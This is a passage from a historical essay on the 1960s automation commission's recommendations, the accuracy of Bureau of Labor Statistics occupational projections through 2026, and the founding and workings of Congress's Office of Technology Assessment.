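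Economists had already published detailed proposals for this, and the commissioners named three of them, Milton Friedman, Robert Lampman and James Tobin. At most, three union leaders and the chairman of IBM may have made the idea more respectable by signing a report that discussed it seriously.

The recommendation that most closely matches a law is one of the less famous ones, to study federal insurance for private pensions, modelled on the insurance of bank deposits. In 1974 Congress set up the Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation, which still insures private pensions. But Senator Vance Hartke of Indiana had already introduced a bill for pension insurance in 1964, after the carmaker Studebaker closed its plant there and thousands of workers lost most or all of their pensions. The workers belonged to Reuther's union, which supported pension insurance. The influence probably ran from the union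 to the commission rather than from the commission to Congress.

### Schools, job banks and moving costs

On education the commissioners mostly endorsed what Congress had just begun. In the spring of 1965 Congress had passed a law to aid schools in poor areas, and that summer Head Start, the preschool programme for poor children, had opened. The commissioners called the first Head Start summer "but a skirmish" and wrote that nobody believed a few weeks could make up for years of disadvantage. The first national evaluation, in 1969, supported this view. It found that the summer courses had no lasting effect and the full-year ones only a small one, though critics disputed its methods.

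The commissioners cited an official estimate that full-year preschool for every child aged three to five who needed it would require 100,000 more classrooms and 133,000 more teachers by 1970. Head Start moved to longer sessions but has never had room for all the children who qualify. The commissioners also recommended two free years of education after high school. Congress instead created grants for students from poorer families in 1972.

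The commission's most forward-looking proposal was a national computer service to match people to jobs. Local centres would feed regional ones, which would feed a national bank of vacancies and job seekers. An employer could have a terminal on the premises, read the details of everyone looking for work and choose whom to interview. Job seekers could search through the public employment service, a private agency or a union.

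Officials in Baltimore opened a simpler version in 1968, in which a computer printed a daily list of vacancies for employment offices, and other cities copied it. The list helped staff look up jobs but did not match anyone to them. The public could not search a national system until 1995, when the Department of Labor and the states launched America's Job Bank on the internet. The department closed it in 2007, by which time commercial websites were doing much the same thing. The commissioners had paid for studies showing that a national system was feasible, so they may have helped the early job banks. But California and the federal employment service were already testing computer matching when the commission reported.

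The commissioners suggested that federal agencies begin by listing all their vacancies with the employment service. Hayes, Reuther and Young added a comment urging the president to order government contractors to do the same. In 1971 Nixon issued an order covering both agencies and contractors, and Congress soon wrote the rule for contractors into law. Nixon's purpose was to find work for veterans returning from Vietnam, which is enough to explain the order without the commission's influence. Contractors must still list most of their vacancies.

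The commissioners also wanted the federal government to take over the employment offices, which states ran with federal money. Standards varied, many labour markets crossed state lines, and state salaries made it hard to recruit good staff. Sporn disagreed. He argued that other states could learn from those that ran excellent offices, whereas a single federal service might become uniformly mediocre. Haggerty broadly agreed with Sporn. Congress left the offices with the states, which still run them.

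Help with moving costs already existed when the commissioners recommended it. Congress had offered it in 1962 to workers who lost their jobs to imports, and since 1963 the Department of Labor had been able to test grants and loans for others. The commissioners wanted to make the trials permanent, but they expected only a modest benefit because they thought fear of an unfamiliar place kept more people from moving than the cost did. Distance could be a barrier within a city too. When one commissioner sent students by bus from Watts, in Los Angeles, to areas with jobs, most of the trips took at least an hour and a half each way.

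The trials did not become a permanent national programme. Congress kept relocation allowances for workers displaced by imports, who had a specific right to them for sixty years, but the Department of Labor stopped admitting new groups in July 2022. Workers displaced by machines never gained that right, though local employment offices may still pay for a move.

### Social accounts

The best evidence that the commissioners influenced policy concerns statistics. They complained that gross national product, the total value of what a country produces, could rise for bad reasons. If a factory pollutes a stream and then builds a filtration plant, both the factory and the plant add to the total. They recommended that the Council of Economic Advisers develop "social accounts" covering the costs of economic innovations, social ills such as crime, progress on needs such as housing, and people's chances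 of getting ahead. They admitted that "accounts" was perhaps the wrong word, since researchers could seldom quantify the links between these things.

The idea was already circulating. *Social Indicators* (Knezo, 1973), a review for Congress, traces it to a NASA-funded project by the American Academy of Arts and Sciences on how the space programme affected society. Raymond Bauer of Harvard edited the resulting book. One contributor, Albert Biderman, had looked for official statistics to track 81 national goals that a presidential commission set out in 1960, and found some for only 59 per cent of the goals.

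Daniel Bell, the automation commission's sociologist, was also close to the Academy and chaired its Commission on the Year 2000. *Predicting the Future of American Society* dates the Academy's commission to 1964 and describes it as a key place for adapting forecasting methods from the RAND Corporation, a defence research institute. The automation commission may therefore have picked up the idea of social accounts from the Academy.

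On 1 March 1966, within weeks of the commission's report, President Johnson ordered the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare to develop social statistics and indicators. John Gardner, who headed the department, had sat on the committee of officials that advised the commission. The department then set up a panel to do the work, and Bell was one of its two chairmen, according to Resources for the Future's *Beyond GNP*. No other recommendation has such direct personal links to what followed. These links do not prove that Johnson acted because of the commission, and he gave the job to a different agency from the one it had named.

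The economist Mancur Olson directed the work. Under his strict test, described in the encyclopedia.com article *Social Indicators*, a figure counted as a social indicator only if a change in the right direction, with everything else equal, meant that people were better off. The health of the population qualified, but the number of doctors did not. The department published *Toward a Social Report* in January 1969, just before Johnson left office. Its chapters covered health, social mobility, the physical environment, poverty, crime, learning and the arts, and participation in society. None dealt with what workers lost when new technology displaced them, which was the item on the commissioners' list closest to the reason Congress had appointed them.

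Senator Walter Mondale of Minnesota wanted to make such reports compulsory. His 1967 bill copied the arrangements that Congress had made for economic policy in 1946, with a council of advisers, an annual report from the president and a joint committee to examine it. Mondale, in *Social Advisers, Social Accounting, and the Presidency*, gave examples of what the government did not know. In 1965 officials could not say who was receiving welfare, and it took almost two years to establish that only about 50,000 of the 7.3 million recipients were men who might be able to work. (His article gives this as less than a tenth of 1 per cent. It is about 0.7 per cent.)

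Mondale also blamed bad measurement for cuts to the Job Corps, which trained poor young people. Auditors had found that it cost $6,000 to $8,000 a year for each trainee and succeeded with 65 per cent of them. Nobody asked whether anything else did better, and the Nixon administration closed enough of the Job Corps to displace some 17,000 trainees. A programme the administration had preferred turned out to succeed with 30 to 50 per cent. Mondale was promoting his own bill, and the two programmes may have counted success differently, but he made a good point that a single figure is useless without a comparison.

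The Johnson and Nixon administrations both supported better social statistics but opposed a new council. Mondale's first bill died in committee. The Senate passed later versions in two successive Congresses, but none became law. Knezo lists the automation commission among half a dozen bodies outside the government that recommended indicators, along with a civil engineers' society and a commission on violence. The encyclopedia article includes the commission's report among several influential calls for social accounts. The commission seems to have been one of many groups that called for such measures.

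The federal government published three large volumes of social indicators, dated 1974, 1978 and 1980, and then stopped. The encyclopedia article attributes this to budget cuts, a conservative administration and doubts that policymakers used the figures. Cobb and Rixford (1998), in *Lessons Learned from the History of Social Indicators*, put more weight on the method, arguing that describing a problem seldom leads to a solution without a theory of what causes it. Both explanations can be true, because a volume that nobody uses is easier to cut. Separate series on subjects such as education, science and crime continued, as did the General Social Survey, which has asked Americans about their lives and opinions since 1972. Britain and the Netherlands went on publishing general social reports after the United States stopped.

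### A body to study national goals

The commissioners wanted their proposed body of private citizens to set out the country's choices without deciding among them. They warned against leaving forecasting entirely to the government, which might suppress forecasts for political reasons.

Nixon set up a National Goals Research Staff in July 1969, three days after his budget office had opposed Mondale's bill as unnecessary. It was part of the White House, so it had none of the independence the commissioners wanted. In its only report, published on 4 July 1970, the staff said that setting goals was not part of its job, and The New York Times called the result a "disappointing evasion of responsibility". The White House then disbanded it. Mondale concluded that such a body needed a basis in law to last. That may be true, but a legal basis was not enough in 2010, when Congress created a commission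 on national indicators in the Affordable Care Act and then did not provide the money to run the system.

| Recommendation | Later measure | Evidence of the commission's influence | Status now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public service jobs | Emergency Employment Act, 1971; CETA, 1973 | Weak: older models existed and recessions explain both laws | Ended in 1981 |
| Income floor for families | Family Assistance Plan, dropped in 1972; earned income tax credit, 1975 | Weak: Friedman and others proposed it first | Tax credit for people with earnings; no general floor |
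| Pension insurance | Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation, 1974 | Weak: exact match, but Hartke's bill came first | Operating |
| Compensatory education | Head Start and federal school aid, both begun in 1965 | None: both came before the report | Operating |
| Computerised job matching | Job banks from 1968; America's Job Bank, 1995–2007 | Possible: it paid for feasibility studies, but trials had begun | Commercial and state websites |
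| Federal employment service | None | None | States run the offices |
| Permanent relocation aid | Allowances for workers hurt by imports | None: these began in 1962 | No general programme; local offices may pay |
| Social accounts | *Toward a Social Report*, 1969; indicator volumes, 1974–80 | Moderate: timing, Bell and Gardner | Separate series by subject |
| Body to study national goals | National Goals Research Staff, 1969–70 | Weak: a different design | Disbanded |

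## The Bureau of Labor Statistics and its employment projections

The automation commission's appendices include a table in which the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), the federal agency that measures employment, prices and productivity, estimated how many people would work in each occupation in 1975. BLS has published similar tables ever since, giving this one more successors than any of the commission's recommendations. Most of the forecast years have now passed, so those forecasts can be checked against actual employment.

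### From productivity studies to job projections

BLS's work on machines and jobs has its roots in the New Deal. In 1935 the Works Progress Administration, which hired unemployed people for public works, set up a National Research Project on re-employment and industrial techniques. Its staff, under David Weintraub, studied how far production methods had changed and how this affected employment, and compiled figures on output per worker for dozens of industries. In 1940 Congress authorised BLS to continue studying productivity and technological change. The war interrupted much of this work, but in 1959 BLS published estimates of output per hour for the whole private economy going back to 1909. The commissioners relied on such figures when they looked for signs of a technological revolution in 1965, and BLS still issues them every quarter.

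Job forecasting at BLS began separately, as careers advice. The agency first issued its *Occupational Outlook Handbook* in 1949, for school counsellors and their pupils. *The quality of BLS projections* (Rosenthal, 1999), a history by the official who then ran the projections office, describes how each early analyst took a few occupations and extended past trends or used a simple relationship such as the number of pupils per teacher. The analysts calculated numbers but published only descriptions, such as that growth would be slow. The first figures BLS published covered 1960 to 1970, and only broad groups such as clerical or service workers.

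Congress had told the commission to identify the occupations that would lose jobs over the next ten years, so it could not use projections for broad groups. BLS supplied detailed ones, which the commission printed in its first appendix volume in February 1966. These were the agency's first detailed projections for the whole economy. According to BLS's *Occupational Manpower and Training Needs* (1971), it had earlier made projections for scientists, engineers and technicians at the request of the National Science Foundation. BLS might well have published something similar to the 1966 tables within a few years anyway, since it needed them for the *Handbook*. It issued a new set every other year for decades and now does so annually.

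### How the matrix works

In its 1966 projections, BLS also introduced the industry-occupation matrix, a method it still uses. This table shows the share of each industry's workers in each occupation. BLS calls an industry's set of shares its staffing pattern.

The analysts first estimate how many people will want to work, based on the population and the proportion of each age group that has a job or is looking for one. They subtract an assumed number of unemployed people to get total employment, and the later figures have to add up to that total.

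Next they divide that total among industries. For this they have relied mainly on input-output analysis, which Wassily Leontief, the commission's critic, invented. They estimate what households, firms, governments and foreigners will buy, then trace each purchase back through its suppliers, for example from a car to steel to iron ore. They divide each industry's output by its expected output per hour to find how much labour it will need. Finally, they multiply each industry's employment by its staffing pattern and add up the results for each occupation.

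Suppose an economy has only factories and hospitals, and the question is how many clerks it will need in ten years.

| | Factories | Hospitals | Total clerks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers now | 1,000 | 500 | |
| Clerks' share now | 10% | 20% | |
| Clerks now | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Workers in ten years | 1,100 | 800 | |
| Clerks' share in ten years | 10% | 15% | |
| Clerks in ten years | 110 | 120 | 230 |

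In this example, the analysts expect computers to reduce clerks from 20 to 15 per cent of hospital staff, and they project 230 clerks across both industries. An analyst who forecast total employment in both industries perfectly but kept clerks at 20 per cent of hospital staff would project 270, 17 per cent too many.

New technology can therefore change the projections in two places. A machine that lets a hospital treat more patients with the same staff raises output per hour, so the industry needs fewer people. A computer that does clerks' work lowers clerks' share of jobs. Neither can reduce the projected total number of jobs, because BLS has already set it from the labour force and the assumed unemployment rate. Analysts who take jobs away from clerks therefore have to give them to other workers.

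This suits a student choosing a career, who wants to know which occupations will grow relative to others. It also means that the later projections, like the commission's, cannot be used to test the fear of mass unemployment.

### How the 1975 projections turned out

According to Rosenthal's review, BLS projected that total employment would grow by 33 per cent between 1960 and 1975, and it grew by 31 per cent. The second figure makes the projection look slightly more accurate than it was, because employment rose from 65.8 million to 84.8 million, or 29 per cent. The 31 per cent figure matches growth from 1960 to 1974, before the worst of the recession.

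The recession pushed unemployment to 8.5 per cent in 1975, far above the 3 per cent that BLS had assumed. The total still came close because BLS had also made a mistake in the opposite direction.

| Millions of people, 1975 | Projected | Actual | Projected minus actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian labour force | 89.9 | 92.6 | −2.7 |
| Unemployed | 2.7 | 7.8 | −5.1 |
| Employed | 87.2 | 84.8 | +2.4 |

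The BLS projections left out 2.7 million people who joined the labour force, most of them women, and 5.1 million who could not find work. If BLS had projected the labour force correctly but kept its assumption about unemployment, it would have overestimated employment by 5.9 per cent instead of 2.9.

BLS had said in 1966 that its figures applied to any year in the mid-1970s in which the assumptions held, not just to 1975. That caveat is a reasonable defence for missing the exact year, and employment did pass the projected level in 1976. But unemployment was still above 7 per cent that year, so the assumptions had not held then either.

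The next set of projections, for 1980, also contained errors that partly offset each other. Carey and Kasunic, two BLS economists checking their own agency's work, found in *Evaluating the 1980 projections of occupational employment* that BLS had underestimated employment by only 2.2 per cent. It had underestimated the civilian labour force by 6.4 per cent, but had again assumed 3 per cent unemployment, when the rate was 7.1. Fullerton, in *How accurate were projections of the 1980 labor force?*, traces the missing workers to the number of women who wanted jobs. In 1965 BLS had expected 40 per cent of women aged 25 to 34 to be in the labour force in 1980, and 65 per cent were. The rise in women's participation was the largest surprise in the labour market in the decade that the commission worried about most, and Fullerton wondered whether anyone in 1965 would have believed a forecast of it.

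The projections for 1975 are given two starting dates. Rosenthal labels them 1960–75, while the commission's tables start in 1964. The staffing patterns came from the 1960 census, the latest then available, and BLS published a separate bulletin comparing 1960 with 1975. But its analysts already had employment totals up to 1965, so they were projecting about ten years ahead. About five of the 33 percentage points of employment growth projected from 1960 had happened by 1964. From that year, when about 69.3 million people had jobs, BLS projected growth of 26 per cent, and actual growth was 22 per cent.

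The projections for individual occupations were less accurate. Census officials had since changed their classification, so BLS could compare only 76 of the 162 occupations in the matrix. The average error was 20.8 per cent. It was 11.2 per cent for occupations with at least 600,000 workers and 32.4 per cent for those with fewer than 50,000.

BLS got the direction right for 64 of the 76 occupations, or 84 per cent. Sixty of the 76 grew, so predicting growth for every occupation would have been right for 79 per cent. BLS correctly projected 59 of the 60 increases but only five of the 16 declines, which were the reason Congress had asked the question.

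Some of the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) projections were very accurate. BLS expected the number of typesetters to fall by 15.1 per cent, and it fell by 15.6 per cent. It also correctly projected that railways would need far fewer locomotive engineers' helpers. However, it expected the number of plasterers to grow by 22 per cent, but almost half of their jobs disappeared. It expected 27 per cent more telephone operators, and there were 3 per cent fewer.

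The errors came mostly from the staffing patterns, the share of each industry's jobs held by each occupation. When BLS economists recalculated a revised version of the projections using the actual size of each industry in 1974, the average error hardly changed, from 16.2 to 16.3 per cent. Perfect knowledge of which industries would grow would therefore not have made the projections more accurate on average. New technology, such as a machine that replaces one occupation, alters these shares, but so do changes in products and in how firms organise work.

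### Whether the projections improved

BLS responded by collecting better data. The census asked households about their jobs once every ten years. In the 1970s BLS began surveying employers every three years. The survey covered many more occupations than the census, and BLS used it for the projections it published from 1980 onwards. Rosenthal compared four sets of detailed projections to see whether the new data had helped. The table adds Carey and Kasunic's totals for 1970–80.

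| Projection set | Projected job growth, % | Actual job growth, % | Occupations scored | Average error, % | Right direction, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960–75 | 33 | 31 | 76 of 162 | 20.8 | 84 |
| 1970–80 | 21 | 24 | 64 of 160 | 22.4 | 78 |
| 1980–90 | 19 | 20 | 132 of 687 | 21.1 | 81 |
| 1984–95 | 15 | 22 | 348 of 500 | 24.0 | 72 |

Rosenthal concluded that accuracy had not improved over time. For broad occupational groups, the first set of projections, for 1960–70, was the most accurate he examined. He had spent much of his career on these projections, so he is unlikely to have judged them too harshly. The comparison is slightly unfair to the last set, because by then BLS could score far more occupations, including many small ones that are hard to forecast. Changes in definitions also made some projections look wrong when they were not. Neither problem explains why twenty years of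 better data did not visibly improve accuracy.

One reason is that the analysts were cautious. *Evaluating the 1990 projections of occupational employment* (Rosenthal 1992) had already found that BLS projected average growth for too many occupations and too little growth for most of those it expected to grow fast. BLS was equally reluctant to forecast losses, and in the 1984–95 set it projected declines for only 39 of 500 occupations. It got the direction wrong for 96 occupations, 80 of which shrank when it had expected them to grow. After these evaluations the analysts became bolder, and they projected declines for 125 occupations in the 1996–2006 set.

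Cautious projections can do harm when people read them as predictions about skills. In August 1981 BLS projected that professional, technical and managerial jobs would make up 28 per cent of employment growth between 1978 and 1990. Some analysts used the projections to argue that technology was filling the economy with low-skilled work. *How Accurate Are Recent BLS Occupational Projections?* (Bishop and Carter, 1991) compared them with actual employment growth up to 1989. Professional, technical and managerial jobs had made up 52 per cent of the growth. Factory operatives, labourers, farm workers and service workers had made up 9 per cent, against a projected 34 per cent. BLS had expected the number of machine operators to rise by 14 per cent, but it fell by 10 per cent.

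Bishop and Carter blamed a change of method. In the 1970s BLS had assumed that past trends in staffing patterns would continue unless it had a reason to think otherwise. For the 1981 projections it mostly assumed that the patterns would not change. It had some justification. The new survey of employers was too recent to show trends, and when Carey and Kasunic tested the 1980 projections, leaving the 1970 staffing patterns unchanged gave an average error of 22.9 per cent, close to the 22.4 per cent BLS got by projecting them. But that test covered 64 detailed occupations, many of them small, and the economy-wide trend towards skilled work was strong during the 1980s.

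Bishop and Carter then tried a simple alternative, extending the 1972 to 1980 trend in each broad occupation's share of employment to 1989. The average error was 6.5 per cent, against 13.3 for BLS. Part of this success was luck, because they chose the method after the results were in, and a more careful version that allowed for the effect of recessions had an error of 8.4 per cent. If the employers' survey replaces the household survey Bishop and Carter used, BLS's error for professional and technical workers vanishes, but its errors for managers and low-skilled workers remain.

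Extrapolating from past trends can miss the effects of new technology. Bishop and Carter's own extrapolation missed the slowdown in clerical jobs that microcomputers caused, because American businesses had bought only about 600,000 of them by 1980. BLS also missed the slowdown in 1981.

By the mid-1980s BLS analysts expected computerised office equipment to limit clerical employment, but they misjudged the size of the effect. They projected that clerical employment would grow by only 11 per cent between 1984 and 1995, and it grew by 21 per cent. Veneri (1997), in *Evaluating the 1995 occupational employment projections*, traced the low figure to the expected spread of this equipment. Many clerical occupations did grow slowly or shrink, as BLS had projected, but several large ones grew faster than projected. Fullerton, Andreassen and Veneri, in *Evaluating the 1995 BLS projections*, found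 that BLS had correctly expected firms to use fewer typists but had underestimated the reduction.

Rough accuracy may be enough for the *Handbook*'s readers. Carey and Kasunic examined 34 occupations for which the 1972–73 edition had used a standard phrase such as "moderate" or "rapid" growth. The edition got the direction wrong for only two, and for about two-thirds of the others its phrase was right or one category off. One of the two was telephone operators, an occupation that the *Handbook* said would grow slowly but that lost 29 per cent of its jobs by 1980.

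### Against a naive model

An error of 20 per cent is hard to judge without knowing how far off a simple guess would have been. BLS now compares its projections with those of a naive model, which for occupations assumes that each keeps its present share of all jobs.

Stekler and Thomas (2005), in *Evaluating BLS labor force, employment, and occupation projections for 2000*, did much to establish this practice. BLS had hired them to suggest better ways of checking its work, and they took the projections that it had published in 1989. They used two naive models. In one, shares of employment stay the same. In the other, they change by as much in the next twelve years as in the previous twelve. To compare them, Stekler and Thomas calculated a dissimilarity index:

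D = ½ × the sum, over all categories, of |projected share − actual share|

The index, D, is the percentage of workers who would have to change category for the projection to match what happened. If a projection puts 60 per cent of workers in services and 40 per cent in industry, and the true split is 65 and 35, D is 5 per cent.

BLS uses almost the same measure in its recent evaluations but does not divide by two, so the table halves its figures to match. The figures come from BLS's *Occupational Projections Evaluation* for 2012–22, published in January 2024, and for 2014–24, published in April 2026.

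| Percentage of workers in the wrong category | BLS | Shares stay the same | Shares change as before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000: 12 broad industries | 3.75 | 6.03 | 3.60 |
| 2000: 174 industries | 6.89 | 10.38 | 8.09 |
| 2000: 9 broad occupations | 2.12 | 3.12 | 4.53 |
| 2000: 338 occupations | 7.64 | 8.43 | – |
| 2022: 22 broad occupations | 4.35 | 5.05 | – |
| 2022: detailed occupations | 8.55 | 8.90 | – |
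| 2024: 22 broad occupations | 4.80 | 5.75 | – |
| 2024: detailed occupations | 9.80 | 10.55 | – |

Every time, BLS's projections were more accurate than assuming that nothing would change. For detailed occupations, though, its modelling and expert judgement reduced the naive model's error by only 4 per cent in 2022 and 7 per cent in 2024. Stekler and Thomas concluded that BLS was mostly about as accurate as simple extrapolation, but clearly better for occupations. Of the 20 industries that grew fastest up to 2000, BLS had identified 12 and the extrapolation 13. Only six of the 20 occupations that BLS had expected to grow fastest did so.

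BLS projected a labour force of 141.1 million for 2000, close to the actual 140.9 million, but this was another case of two errors cancelling out. The Census Bureau had projected too small a population, and BLS had expected too large a share of it to be in the labour force.

The April 2026 evaluation looks better on direction than on size. BLS reports that it correctly projected growth or decline for occupational groups 86 per cent of the time, up from 77 per cent in the previous evaluation. As in 1975, the comparison to make is with someone who says that everything will grow. Four of the 22 broad groups declined between 2014 and 2024, so that person would have scored 82 per cent. (The 86 per cent is also hard to reconcile with BLS's other counts. It had projected two declines and there were four, in which case it must have been right about 16, 18 or 20 of the 22 groups, or 73, 82 or 91 per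 cent. The published figure may cover a different set of groups.)

BLS projected average employment growth of 6.5 per cent over the decade, far below the actual 12.9 per cent. It attributed the difference to the recovery from the Great Recession of 2007–09 and the expansion after the pandemic. Its projection for 2012–22 had also been too low, at 10.8 per cent against an actual 13.2 per cent. Comparing shares does not reveal such errors, because every share can be right even when the total is badly wrong.

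BLS's *Industry Projections Evaluation* shows that the agency expected manufacturing jobs, the most interesting case for anyone worried about automation, to fall slightly between 2014 and 2024, to 11.4 million. They rose to 12.8 million. BLS also underestimated employment in transport and warehousing by 28 per cent. Its projections were more accurate than the naive model's in 12 of 16 sectors, but the model was a weak benchmark. It extended a straight line drawn through the ten years up to 2014, which included the recession, and put construction employment in 2024 at 3.5 million when the true figure was 8.2 million.

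### Staff, surveys and the dismissal of the commissioner

In 1982 Carey and Kasunic could explain why the projected employment total for 1980 was nearly right, because BLS had evaluated its labour force projections at the same time. Nobody outside the agency can easily do this for 2024. BLS announced with its latest evaluations, in April 2026, that it had not evaluated the labour force or macroeconomic projections for 2014–24, which produce the total. Its *Projections Evaluations Homepage* gives no reason. Without those evaluations, readers cannot tell how much of the growth that the projection missed came from a larger labour force and how much from lower unemployment. BLS had earlier decided not to evaluate any of its 2010–20 projections, because the pandemic distorted the figures for 2020, according to its *Methods of Projections Evaluation*.

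On 1 August 2025 the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) reported that employers had added just over 70,000 jobs in July, and it cut its estimate of job growth in May and June by a total of 258,000. Hours later President Trump dismissed the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, and accused her of faking the numbers, according to CBS News' *Trump nominates government economist to lead Bureau of Labor Statistics*. She was in the second year of a four-year term. BLS routinely revises these figures as late survey responses arrive, although the revisions that day were unusually large. The American Statistical Association's *The Nation's Data at Risk* (2025) points out that the commissioner plays no part in producing the job estimates and sees them only shortly before their release.

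Trump's first choice as a replacement, the economist E. J. Antoni, had criticized BLS, and the White House withdrew the nomination after some Republicans objected. The Senate confirmed Brett Matsumoto, an inflation specialist who had joined BLS in 2015, by 51 votes to 47 on 7 August 2026. Mutikani (2026) reported for Reuters that BLS had again published large downward revisions hours earlier. There was no evidence that anyone had manipulated the data before or after the dismissal. After the dismissal, the agency kept reporting bad news, including months of job losses.

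BLS also faces a slower problem, a shortage of money and staff. Mutikani describes years of inadequate funding under both parties and the loss of many experienced economists and statisticians in the federal layoffs and resignations of 2025. More than a third of the agency's senior posts were vacant at the start of 2026. BLS cut the sample of prices that it collects for the consumer price index and stopped publishing about 350 producer price indexes. It could not collect the household survey during the 43-day government shutdown of autumn 2025, so the United States has no official unemployment rate for that October, the first gap in the series. The share of households that answer the survey also fell, from about 90 per cent in 2013 to less than 70 per cent by 2025.

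One missing month of data hardly matters to a ten-year projection. Falling survey response matters more, because small occupations already have large sampling errors. The loss of specialists may matter most, because each staffing pattern depends in part on analysts' knowledge of particular workplaces, such as insurance offices. In 1985 GAO, the audit agency of Congress, found that BLS made "judgmental adjustments" when its models gave inconsistent results. Rosenthal wrote that the analysts' own studies of an occupation carried great weight where they conflicted with the statistical trend.

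### AI in the projections

BLS treats AI as it treated office computers. Its analysts ask which tasks in an occupation the technology could take over and how quickly employers will adopt it, and then change the occupation's share in the staffing patterns. For 2023–33, they expected the number of insurance claims adjusters to fall by 4.4 per cent and the number of software developers to rise by 17.9 per cent, because they thought demand for software would outweigh the gain in each programmer's output. For 2024–34, BLS projected that office and administrative jobs would fall by 3.9 per cent, or about 762,000. An August 2026 BLS factsheet lists legal services among the industries whose figures the analysts changed for the latest projections, though only some of the listed changes reflect technology.

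In August 2026, alongside its 2025–35 projections, BLS published a new data product to help people plan their careers. It compares occupations by their theoretical exposure to AI, meaning what the technology could do in a job, and their observed exposure, meaning what people already use it for. BLS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* calls any effect of AI on employment highly uncertain. An exposed worker may lose the job or do more of the same work, so the categories do not predict which occupations will shrink.

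BLS had flagged 18 occupations, with about 10 million jobs, as exposed to AI. Early figures show that their employment fell by 0.2 per cent between May 2024 and May 2025, while total employment rose by 0.8 per cent, according to Bloomberg Tax's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses* (2026). The group included medical secretaries, whose numbers are growing fast, so the other occupations did worse than the group's average. A gap of one percentage point in one year is too little evidence to distinguish the effect of AI from other causes, such as the long decline of secretarial work. Members of Congress have proposed bills to collect better data.

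BLS projects 5.9 million additional jobs for 2025–35, growth of 3.5 per cent, after 10.9 per cent in the previous ten years (FOX 10 Phoenix's *The 10 fastest-growing jobs in America over the next decade* (2026)). BLS still assumes full employment in the final year, so its projection of total employment depends mainly on how many people will be available to work, and an ageing population holds that number down. The slowdown is therefore not a forecast of what AI will do. If AI left millions of people without jobs by 2035, the projection would be wrong in the same way as the one for 1975.

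From the 1978–90 projections until the mid-1990s, BLS published versions with high and low economic growth alongside its main projections. Neither version varied the speed at which firms adopted new machines. BLS dropped them with the 1996–2006 projections because few people used them, and some who did mistook the gap between high and low for a margin of error. It now publishes a single set of projections, which includes its analysts' judgment of how fast AI will spread.

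## How the Office of Technology Assessment worked, 1972–1995

In 1972 Congress created its own agency, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), to study the likely good and bad effects of technologies. In the 1960s many members had grown tired of getting their technical facts from the executive branch, which was usually also asking them for money. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), for example, is part of the Department of Labor, so its staff ultimately work for the president. In the 1980s OTA's staff returned to the automation commission's question, this time for robots and computerised factories.

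### Why Congress wanted its own advisers

In August 1963, Senator Edward Bartlett of Alaska said that when committees wanted expert advice, they often heard from the scientists who had thought up a programme and would spend the money if Congress approved it. He proposed a congressional science office, but the bill never reached the Senate floor.

The idea survived in a House subcommittee under Emilio Daddario, a Connecticut Democrat. *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?* (Kunkle, 1995) describes how Daddario came to want Congress to have better answers to the questions already before it, and someone to warn it about pollution and other side effects before they became serious. By 1966 he was calling this technology assessment.

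Business leaders suspected that assessment meant regulation, and critics called it "technology harassment". The economist Larry Ruff told the subcommittee that societies were too complicated for any committee to trace a technology's effects, even past ones. He thought Congress should simply charge polluters. Daddario answered that the office would supply information and would not regulate anything. From then on, supporters talked less about managing technology and more about standing up to the executive branch.

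Kunkle doubts that the bill would have passed without that argument, and the 1972 debate supports this view. Under the draft, the president would have appointed four of the eleven members of the office's board. Jack Brooks of Texas counted three more who would probably side with the president, including the office's director, and complained that this would give the president a seven-to-four majority. The House accepted Brooks's amendment for a board made up only of members of Congress, then passed the bill by 256 votes to 118. Democrats voted 180 to 39 in favour, while Republicans split 76 to 79. President Nixon signed it in October 1972, and OTA opened in early 1974 with Daddario as its first director.

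### What the law set up

The legal terms in the table come from the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*. The notes on practice come from Kunkle; The New Atlantis' *Science and Congress*, a history of the agency; and Statecraft's *How to Assess the Future's Technologies*, an interview with Peter Blair, a former OTA assistant director.

| Feature | The 1972 act | Practice |
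|---|---|---|
| Board | Six senators and six representatives, half from each party, plus the director without a vote | By the late 1980s many members also chaired committees |
| Director | Chosen by the board for up to six years; the board may dismiss the director sooner | Four directors in 21 years |
| Advisory council | Ten members of the public and the heads of two other congressional agencies | Little say over topics |
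| Requests for studies | From committee chairs, the board, or the director after consulting the board | Mostly from committee chairs |
| Information | Federal agencies must supply it on request | Some officials resisted, and board members stepped in |
| Subpoena | The board may issue one by majority vote | Apparently never used |
| Laboratories | OTA may not run laboratories, pilot plants or test facilities | Staff relied on published research, visits and experts |

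A committee chair could request a study alone or on behalf of the committee's senior minority member or a majority of its members. Chairs therefore controlled most of the agenda, which left little room for the early warnings Daddario wanted. The advisory council might have supplied them, but when its members began suggesting subjects at their first joint meeting with the board, a board member reminded them that they did not make policy. The board approved OTA's first study, on generic drugs, without waiting for the council to meet. The council's chairman resigned in 1975.

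Blair told Statecraft that nobody used the subpoena because board members who chaired committees could already demand documents through those committees, and probably thought it would be an overreach for OTA to do so itself. The threat of a subpoena was useful when a programme manager was slow to hand over, say, cost and performance data on new energy technologies.

Because of the ban on laboratories, OTA's staff could judge other people's evidence but could not run their own tests. When a committee asked about lie detectors in 1983, the staff reviewed the existing studies. This worked well where researchers had already done the experiments, and less well for a technology with few users.

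Congress gave OTA $2 million for 1974 and $21.3 million for 1995, its largest budget without adjusting for inflation. From 1985 Congress limited the permanent staff to 143, but OTA also used contractors. Over its life OTA issued about 750 publications, but only a few hundred were book-length assessments. The rest were background papers, memoranda, case studies and workshop proceedings.

The cost of a single study is less clear. The New Atlantis puts it at around half a million dollars. *In Memoriam* (Houghton, 1995), a tribute by a Republican congressman who had fought to save the agency, reports about 20 new projects a year. At half a million dollars each, these would total $10 million, less than half the 1995 budget, so that estimate probably leaves out overheads and shorter pieces of work. Dividing the whole budget by 20 gives just over $1 million a project. The automation commission's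 $1 million limit in 1965 was worth nearly $5 million by 1995, enough for four or five OTA studies at the higher cost per project.

### One study from request to release

OTA's study of factory automation began with a public workshop on robots in 1981. OTA worked on request, but its staff sometimes suggested subjects to committee aides, and they had begun exploring this one before the full study started. Two Senate committees, a House subcommittee on labour standards and the Joint Economic Committee, which had held the 1955 automation hearings under an earlier name, formally requested the study. OTA normally required a committee's senior minority member to agree to a request, and the board had to approve it before work began.

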